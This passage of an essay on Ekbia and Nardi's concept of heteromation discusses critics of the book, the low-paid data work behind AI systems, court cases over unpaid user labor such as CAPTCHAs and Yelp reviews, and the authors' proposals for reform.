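Another section of chapter 10 is titled "The Power Law Society and Its Winners". Under a power law, a few people get most of the rewards and nearly everyone else gets very little. The success of a few famous YouTube channels can therefore lead thousands of people to make videos that will never earn anything. Hoping for that success is a different motive from enjoying the work, and it depends on people overestimating their chances or being content with a small one.

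Ekbia and Nardi see a more general cause behind these rewards. According to O'Hara's summary of pages 82 and 83, the reasons people work for free are obscure until one considers the anxiety and insecurity that capitalism produces. Chapter 5, on communicative labor, is subtitled "A Story of Separation" and connects social media to mobility and the desire to stay in touch. This explanation makes sense for someone who has moved across the country for a job. It also implies that people with secure jobs and friends nearby should do less unpaid work online, which a survey could check.

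O'Hara complains that the book usually portrays people as passive victims. On page 85, for example, Ekbia and Nardi write that lenders "enticed" people to buy houses they could not afford, as if the buyers bore no responsibility. He thinks the book treats the people who buy a billion smartphones a year as dupes who pay for the means of their own exploitation, when the simpler explanation is that they want phones. Ekbia and Nardi also say that capitalists make the decisions about food and essential services (p. 206), but O'Hara replies that capitalists make them in response to what everyone else buys.

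The complaint has some basis. Nardi and Ekbia write that people are "seduced" into gaming and social media, and Nardi says that participants are usually unaware of the value that others extract. But she also says that people do much of this labor "voluntarily, with enthusiasm", and that nothing is inherently wrong with it. She objects to who gets the wealth, and she thinks the remedy is political and would leave the activity itself unchanged.

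On this view, enjoyment and exploitation can coexist. A modder may love writing add-ons, know that Blizzard profits from them, and still have reason to complain that she gets none of the money. A nurse who loves her job can also be underpaid. Consumer choice does not rule out exploitation either, since someone who buys a phone chooses among the phones on sale but has no say in how the maker divides its profits. However, Ekbia and Nardi lack a standard for a fair share. If the modder would gladly have written the add-on for free, and no paid programmer lost work because of it, it is not obvious what Blizzard owes her.

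### Whether the cases form one thing

Spinuzzi doubts that self-checkout, social media and Mechanical Turk belong together. A self-checkout shopper takes over a service that used to come with the goods, a social media user creates value just by using the product, and a Mechanical Turk worker does casual piecework.

| Case | Main return to the person | Did employees do this before? | What stopping would cost |
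|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | Contact and attention | Mostly no | Some contact with friends |
| Mechanical Turk | About $2 an hour (2017) | Sometimes | Income |
| Self-checkout | Speed, perhaps lower prices | Yes | A wait for a cashier |
| Game add-ons | A better game, recognition | In part | Little |
| Working with Paro | Wages, some rest | Yes, as part of care | Perhaps trouble at work |
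| Helping at banking kiosks | Good relations with neighbors | Yes, in bank branches | Disappointed neighbors |
| Citizen science | Learning, company | In part | Little |

In every row, an organization benefits from effort that it pays little or nothing extra for. The same is true of flat-pack furniture, which customers assemble themselves, and of supermarkets, where shoppers have fetched their own goods for about a century. The definition of heteromation excludes these because they do not involve a computer network. But using self-checkout is more like fetching goods from a supermarket shelf than like using Twitter, so the network may not be its most important feature.

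Irani gives the best reason for keeping the cases together. Scholars tend to study them separately and coin a term for each, such as "playbor" for work that is also play, or "ghost work" for the hidden labor behind machine learning. The usual topics are surveillance, targeted advertising and gig work, and the kiosk helpers fit none of them. Ekbia and Nardi included them by asking who makes any given system work and who gets the proceeds.

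This is an advantage, but it only shows that heteromation is worth asking about, and the answers can still differ from case to case. Irani herself says that labor like the kiosk helpers' is not unique to computing, and compares them to older people in Italy who provide social services as unpaid volunteers while the state cuts back. Someone who wanted to help the kiosk workers might learn more from the Italian volunteers than from Facebook users.

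### Race and gender

Irani also criticizes Ekbia and Nardi for not engaging with feminist scholarship or scholarship on race. Ekbia and Nardi show that companies treat certain human abilities as free for the taking, but they do not ask whose abilities these tend to be. She argues that the answer goes back to colonialism, slavery and gender relations, and that people come to regard work as menial or mechanical when women or racial minorities do it. She sees Mechanical Turk, the subject of her own research, as a new version of the division of labor in early computing, when scientists got the credit and the human "computers" who worked for them did not.

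Irani's most telling example comes from Lisa Nakamura, who wrote about Black women on Twitter. When these women report the harassment they receive, they help the company moderate its site without pay. Irani says that such cases complicate the claim that people take part for emotional satisfaction. The women get no pleasure from reporting abuse, and Twitter does not make them do it; they report it because they want it to stop. One could call this coercion, but the pressure comes from other users, not the company that benefits.

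The example also affects how to measure heteromated labor. Two people may spend the same number of hours on Twitter, but the one who attracts more abuse does more unpaid moderation. Ekbia and Nardi's five kinds do not capture this difference because they distinguish work by the ability it requires.

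## Automation, AI and the authors' proposals for change

The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm, also sorts work by the abilities it requires. In a 2017 report on automation, it distinguished five abilities, including sensory perception and social skills. It estimated that existing machines could do at least 30 percent of the activities in about 60 percent of occupations. Its estimate was 100 percent for sewing machine operators and almost zero for psychiatrists.

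Nardi and Ekbia responded to McKinsey's report in their 2017 blog post. McKinsey had concluded that automation would bring the expected gains only if people worked alongside machines. Nardi and Ekbia reply that people already do, for little or no money, and that McKinsey overlooked them. When they wrote the post, US Treasury Secretary Steve Mnuchin had recently dismissed the loss of American jobs to AI as a matter for the distant future, and former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers had likened that view to denying climate change. Nardi and Ekbia call the dispute "a false battle between AI and people". They want economists to stop arguing about how soon AI will arrive and to ask whether human needs should be at the center of economic policy.

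When a store installs self-checkout machines, a study of occupations records that technology replaced a cashier but omits the part of her job that shoppers now do unpaid. She has lost her job either way, though, so the contest between workers and machines is still real for her.

Ekbia and Nardi's 2018 article contains an example that fits the phrase even less well. They write that Uber plans to replace its drivers, who already work without benefits, with automated vehicles. The drivers really would then be competing with AI, and Ekbia and Nardi warn that millions of taxi and truck drivers could lose their living. Uber would first exploit a mass of workers and then get rid of them, satisfying both of the desires that Caffentzis attributes to capitalists.

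The same article notes that unemployment was historically low despite automation, and says the problem is the quality of jobs. Starbucks paid its nonmanagers an average of $9.43 an hour, or $18,860 for fifty weeks of full-time work before tips. Ekbia and Nardi concede that such jobs are not heteromated, but say they accompany heteromation as another source of cheap labor. Lasting job losses from AI would weaken their view if low unemployment supported it in 2018.

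In their 2019 article, Ekbia and Nardi treat the fear that human labor will become irrelevant as an old one, which Marx and John Maynard Keynes had already debated. The title alludes to Keynes's 1930 essay on the economic prospects of his generation's grandchildren, in which he expected a working week of about fifteen hours. According to the journal's abstract, Ekbia and Nardi sketch several possible futures, so they do not treat the outcome as settled. History is a useful warning against panic, but it cannot show that AI will leave as much work for people as earlier machines did, because machines such as the loom could not learn the jobs that displaced workers took next.

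### The labor behind AI

AI seems at first to support Ekbia and Nardi's argument, because developers have relied on a great deal of data work, which means labeling, cleaning, rating and moderating data for AI systems. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) divides the human contribution into preparation, verification and impersonation. In preparation for a speech recognition system, for example, some workers record their voices and others transcribe the recordings. Verification includes red teaming, in which workers try to provoke a system into harmful output. In impersonation, a person secretly does what the customer believes the software is doing.

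*Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, a 2026 essay in the Weizenbaum Journal, describes the work people do to prepare chatbots. Moderators remove harmful material from text that developers have collected online. Other workers then write good answers to sample questions, and annotators rank several of the model's answers so that developers can train it to give answers that people prefer.

In *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, Nemer and Sobral (2025) apply Ekbia and Nardi's concept to the labor behind AI. They argue that platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Appen extract value from workers while hiding them behind an illusion of machine intelligence. A notice with the same title from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes their claim that this labor "does not merely supplement automation; it animates it".

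Both works use the older meaning of heteromation, in which a system needs people to function. The Weizenbaum essay defines the term that way, and Nemer and Sobral call AI systems heteromated because they are "dependent on human labor". Under that meaning, a highly paid programmer's work fixing a model's code would also count as heteromated labor. The 2017 definition also requires the labor to be free or cheap, so the evidence on pay is more important than the evidence on dependence.

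The Weizenbaum essay cites figures from surveys that the International Labour Organization conducted in India and Kenya in 2022 and 2023. Indian data workers earned $3.90 an hour on microtask platforms and $2.20 at outsourcing firms, while Kenyans earned $1.10 in both settings. About 55 percent of the Indian workers and up to half of the Kenyans had an education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Over half of the employees at the Indian outsourcing firms had no social security coverage. Some content moderators had to complete a task every 50 seconds.

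So companies do get skilled work cheaply, but the Indian figures don't fit Ekbia and Nardi's explanation well. Ekbia and Nardi stress that heteromation frees companies from their obligations to employees, yet the Indian workers with employment contracts earned less per hour than the independent contractors. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since crowd workers do some supplementary tasks without pay, according to *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of research on AI and workplace safety. Still, the difference suggests that this labor is cheap mostly because there are no better jobs nearby.

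Evidence from elsewhere is similar. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey of more than 5,000 data workers in Europe, many of them highly educated people with limited access to the ordinary labor market, such as migrants or those caring for relatives. For *Ghostcrafting AI*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months studying platform workers in Bangladesh, who rented computers in internet cafés and followed tutorials in languages they barely knew. These workers hoped for prestige and a better life but got low wages and unreliable payments. They had tried hard to get this work, so they were hardly dupes, but they had few good alternatives.

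An AI company that hires an outsourcing firm in Nairobi is doing what companies have long done with data entry and call centers, so explaining it does not require a new law of accumulation. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* also compares the arrangement to earlier outsourcing, and observes that it lets AI producers benefit from data workers without managing them or setting their wages. The paper warns that laws on platform labor may not cover many of these workers, because they do not work for platforms.

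### When AI replaces people

eTrade for all's *The Artificial Intelligence illusion* puts the argument about jobs more strongly than Ekbia and Nardi do: AI is less about replacing people than about relying on workers with low pay and little protection. But a company can do both, and the proportions matter. TechSpot (2026) reported on a US Senate hearing about the remote staff, some of them in the Philippines, who help Waymo's driverless taxis. It later corrected its story, because the staff advise the software and do not drive the cars. Suppose that 1,000 ordinary taxis need 1,000 drivers at any one time, and 1,000 driverless ones need 30 advisers. The driverless fleet depends on hidden workers, as Nemer and Sobral would expect, but 970 people fewer have work.

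Employers can also reduce jobs by hiring fewer people, which a count of layoffs misses. *Extraction by Design* (2025), an editorial in IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society, observes that many employers seem eager to replace staff with AI or to hire less in future, even where this is poor strategy. If such losses greatly exceed the new data work, AI and people really are in competition for work. Ekbia and Nardi's separate complaint, that many of the remaining workers earn too little, would still be right.

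Data workers can also lose their work to AI, and the Tribunal in League of Legends is an early example. According to Nardi, who draws on Yubo Kou's research, the company collected players' judgments for three years and automated the system once those judgments had established norms of behavior. Many players wanted the Tribunal back because they thought the software did not understand the context of play. Ekbia and Nardi's 2014 paper describes heteromation as drawing people back in after automation, but here heteromation came first, and the players' unpaid work helped to make them unnecessary.

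AI companies do something similar when they train a model on annotators' rankings and let it judge further answers. They also have AI models rate answers against written principles, which replaces some human labels. If annotators then move on to harder questions, or the work moves from Nairobi to Manila, the companies still depend on hidden human work. But if the human time behind AI systems, paid and unpaid, keeps shrinking while the companies grow, then they do not need masses of cheap labor, and this part of the thesis is wrong.

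Some AI developers now pay doctors, lawyers and programmers professional rates to write and grade answers. These experts are as invisible to users as a moderator in Kenya, but their labor is not cheap, so it falls outside the definition of heteromation. The thesis would lose one of its best current cases if they replaced low-paid annotators, but if they worked alongside them, it would still apply to a smaller part of the industry.

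If only human labor creates new value, as Ekbia and Nardi's Marxian theory holds, the general rate of profit should fall in an economy that uses AI to produce far more with far fewer workers. A lasting rise would be evidence against the theory, but high profits at AI companies alone would not, since those could come out of other firms' surplus.

### Claims for payment

AI developers also use work that people finished long ago. *Extraction by Design* recounts how Anthropic bought millions of second-hand books, cut them up and scanned them, and took another seven million from pirate databases. A California court accepted the scanning as fair use, which allows some copying without permission under US copyright law, but not the use of pirated files. Under a settlement in September 2025, writers whose books were pirated could claim $3,000 each.

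This is closer to accumulation by dispossession than to heteromation. A novelist who published in 1995 did not take part in any AI system, and the developer does not need her to write anything else. Dispossession is an imperfect fit, though, because she still has her book and can keep selling it. People who answer questions on a forum today fit heteromation better if developers depend on fresh answers.

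The authors had a property right to enforce. People who claimed payment for their labor did much worse in court. Janine Berg opens her 2017 review of Ekbia and Nardi's book in the International Labour Review with two such lawsuits, one against Google and one against Yelp.

Gabriela Rojas-Lozano had to type two distorted words to open a Gmail account. She said only one checked that she was human. The other came from a scanned text that Google's software could not read, and Google profited from the transcription. Courthouse News reported that she complained Google was getting free labor by not disclosing this. The federal court for northern California dismissed the case on February 3, 2016, in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc*.

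*Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs* (2016), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, sets out the judge's reasons. She found no misrepresentation that mattered and no economic injury, and wrote that "Google's profit is not Plaintiff's damage". She rejected the unfair conduct claim because any harm from a few seconds of typing did not outweigh the benefits, which included a free email account and improvements to Google Maps and Google Books. She also thought it would defy common sense for Rojas-Lozano to say she would have refused to type the word if she had known its purpose. Goldman, a law professor, comments that one side should not have to pay the other just because it gained more from an exchange.

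The ruling shows why this kind of labor is so hard to price. The court looked at what each person had lost, while Ekbia and Nardi look at the total. If the second word takes five seconds, that time is worth one cent at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, which is too little to sue over. If ten million people do it, Google receives nearly 14,000 hours of transcription, worth about $100,000 at the same wage.

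In *Jeung v. Yelp*, three reviewers claimed that Yelp had hired them, directed their writing and fired them, and so owed them wages. Judge Richard Seeborg dismissed the claim in August 2015, in a decision that *Does Yelp have to pay people who submit reviews* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2015) reproduces in large part. He took "hired" to mean that the plaintiffs had opened accounts and "fired" to mean that Yelp had closed them. He considered them at most volunteers, who work for their own purposes without expecting pay and are not covered by federal wage law. He let them amend the complaint but doubted that they could show any employment relationship. *"Yelping" Does Not Entitle You To Minimum Wage* (National Law Review, 2015) notes that an appeals court had earlier rejected a similar claim by bloggers for the Huffington Post.

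Such claims do not always fail. *Court Says Yelp Reviewers Aren't Employees* (2015), also on Goldman's blog, cites a lawsuit over AOL's volunteer "Community Leaders" of the late 1990s that ended in a $15 million settlement. Goldman adds that employment law has no clear exemption for people who volunteer for a profit-making company. But he thinks customers often do useful things for a business without working for it, such as filling in a suggestion card.

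The rulings confirm Ekbia and Nardi's point that companies can profit from users' contributions without owing them wages, but they do not support the claim that users are workers. Like Robinson, Seeborg denies that people who write when and what they like are working for the platform. The Google ruling also goes against Ekbia and Nardi's complaint that such arrangements are unfair, at least where each person gives up only a few seconds.

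### Protection that depends on a job

Chapter 11, whose subtitle refers to "institutional implosion", is about the institutions that modern societies have built around paid work. According to Blunden, Ekbia and Nardi believe that heteromation has irrevocably changed welfare, employment, retirement, insurance, training and education. In their blog post, Ekbia and Nardi ask what will happen to social security, workers' compensation and the rest of the safety net as secure jobs disappear.

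In the United States, for example, employers pay half of the Social Security tax on wages, and many provide health insurance. When unpaid reviewers replace a paid critic, those contributions stop. The reviewers may have other jobs that provide these benefits, but the critic loses her income and her insurance. The same happens if software replaces her, so the chapter's concern applies even if AI needs few hidden workers.

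The ILO surveys suggest that making people employees, the obvious remedy, is not enough, because even Indian data workers with formal contracts often had no social security, sick leave or paid holidays. Employment would also do nothing for people who, like Yelp's reviewers, do not want a job with the company. Ekbia and Nardi therefore look for ways to make a decent life depend less on having an employer.

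### Utopias and their critics

In chapter 12, "Utopias", Ekbia and Nardi propose taking social reproduction out of the market. Social reproduction means the work and goods that keep people alive and able to work, such as food, housing and care. Irani commends their aim of making the supply of these things more stable and sharing them more fairly. The reforms she lists include a universal basic income, the use of data in farming, a culture of repair, and automation. Ekbia and Nardi do not object to machines doing more of the work, but they criticize reformers who would leave capitalists in control of the machines.

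A basic income, paid to everyone whether or not they work, would let a Mechanical Turk worker turn down badly paid tasks. Its effect on unpaid labor is harder to predict. Such labor depends on someone else covering the contributors' living costs, so a basic income would subsidize it at public expense. People might write more reviews and game add-ons while Yelp and Blizzard still paid them nothing. Taxing the companies that profit would deal with this objection without anyone having to work out what each review was worth.

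Ekbia and Nardi also draw on André Gorz, a French social philosopher who wanted people to work and consume less. On page 189 they say that his idea of simplicity rules out a new cell phone every year, extravagant international travel and driving large vehicles to the grocery store. O'Hara objects that people seem to want these things when they can have them, and that taxing the rich, which Ekbia and Nardi favor, would not persuade everyone else to give up phones and foreign holidays. He adds that many people already work and consume little because they are unemployed, and that they tend to be very unhappy. He asks why Gorz's version would be any more pleasant than a recession.

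Unemployed people did not choose their free time and often cannot pay the rent, whereas someone with a basic income, secure housing and a twenty-hour week would have chosen her free time and could pay her rent. Gorz's ideal is therefore much more attractive if the other reforms come first. But O'Hara's point about phones and cars is harder to answer, because voters who want more goods are unlikely to support a program that offers them fewer.

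He also complains that the book has no "road map" from the present to its ideals. Nardi did suggest some first steps in a talk to anthropologists in December 2017. Researchers could set up open think tanks and learn to write for policymakers, or pool their money to support an activist, with a contract and quarterly meetings. These ideas are practical but very small compared with the goal of removing food and housing from the market.

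Irani argues that Ekbia and Nardi look for allies in the wrong place. In this chapter they mainly address economists and business writers, and neglect social movements that already fight for democratic control of technology. On page 208 they dismiss indigenous movements as "disconnected" and "doomed" resistance to modernity. Irani replies that the campaign at Standing Rock against an oil pipeline used media, environmental reports and alliances with other movements, on behalf of everyone who needs the water. The pipeline still opened in 2017, so the example is better evidence against "disconnected" than against "doomed". Her other example, the Tribal Digital Village, is stronger evidence against "doomed", because indigenous communities there built technology infrastructure that supports their own sovereignty. This is close to what Ekbia and Nardi want for everyone.

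Data workers have also begun to organize. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* points to the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators, launched in Nairobi, and calls for independent audits of working conditions, limits on exposure to traumatic material and a ban on inhumane quotas. Moderators can threaten to stop work together, and a company would soon notice if they did. Yelp's reviewers would find this harder, since most are strangers to one another and anyone with an account can replace them.
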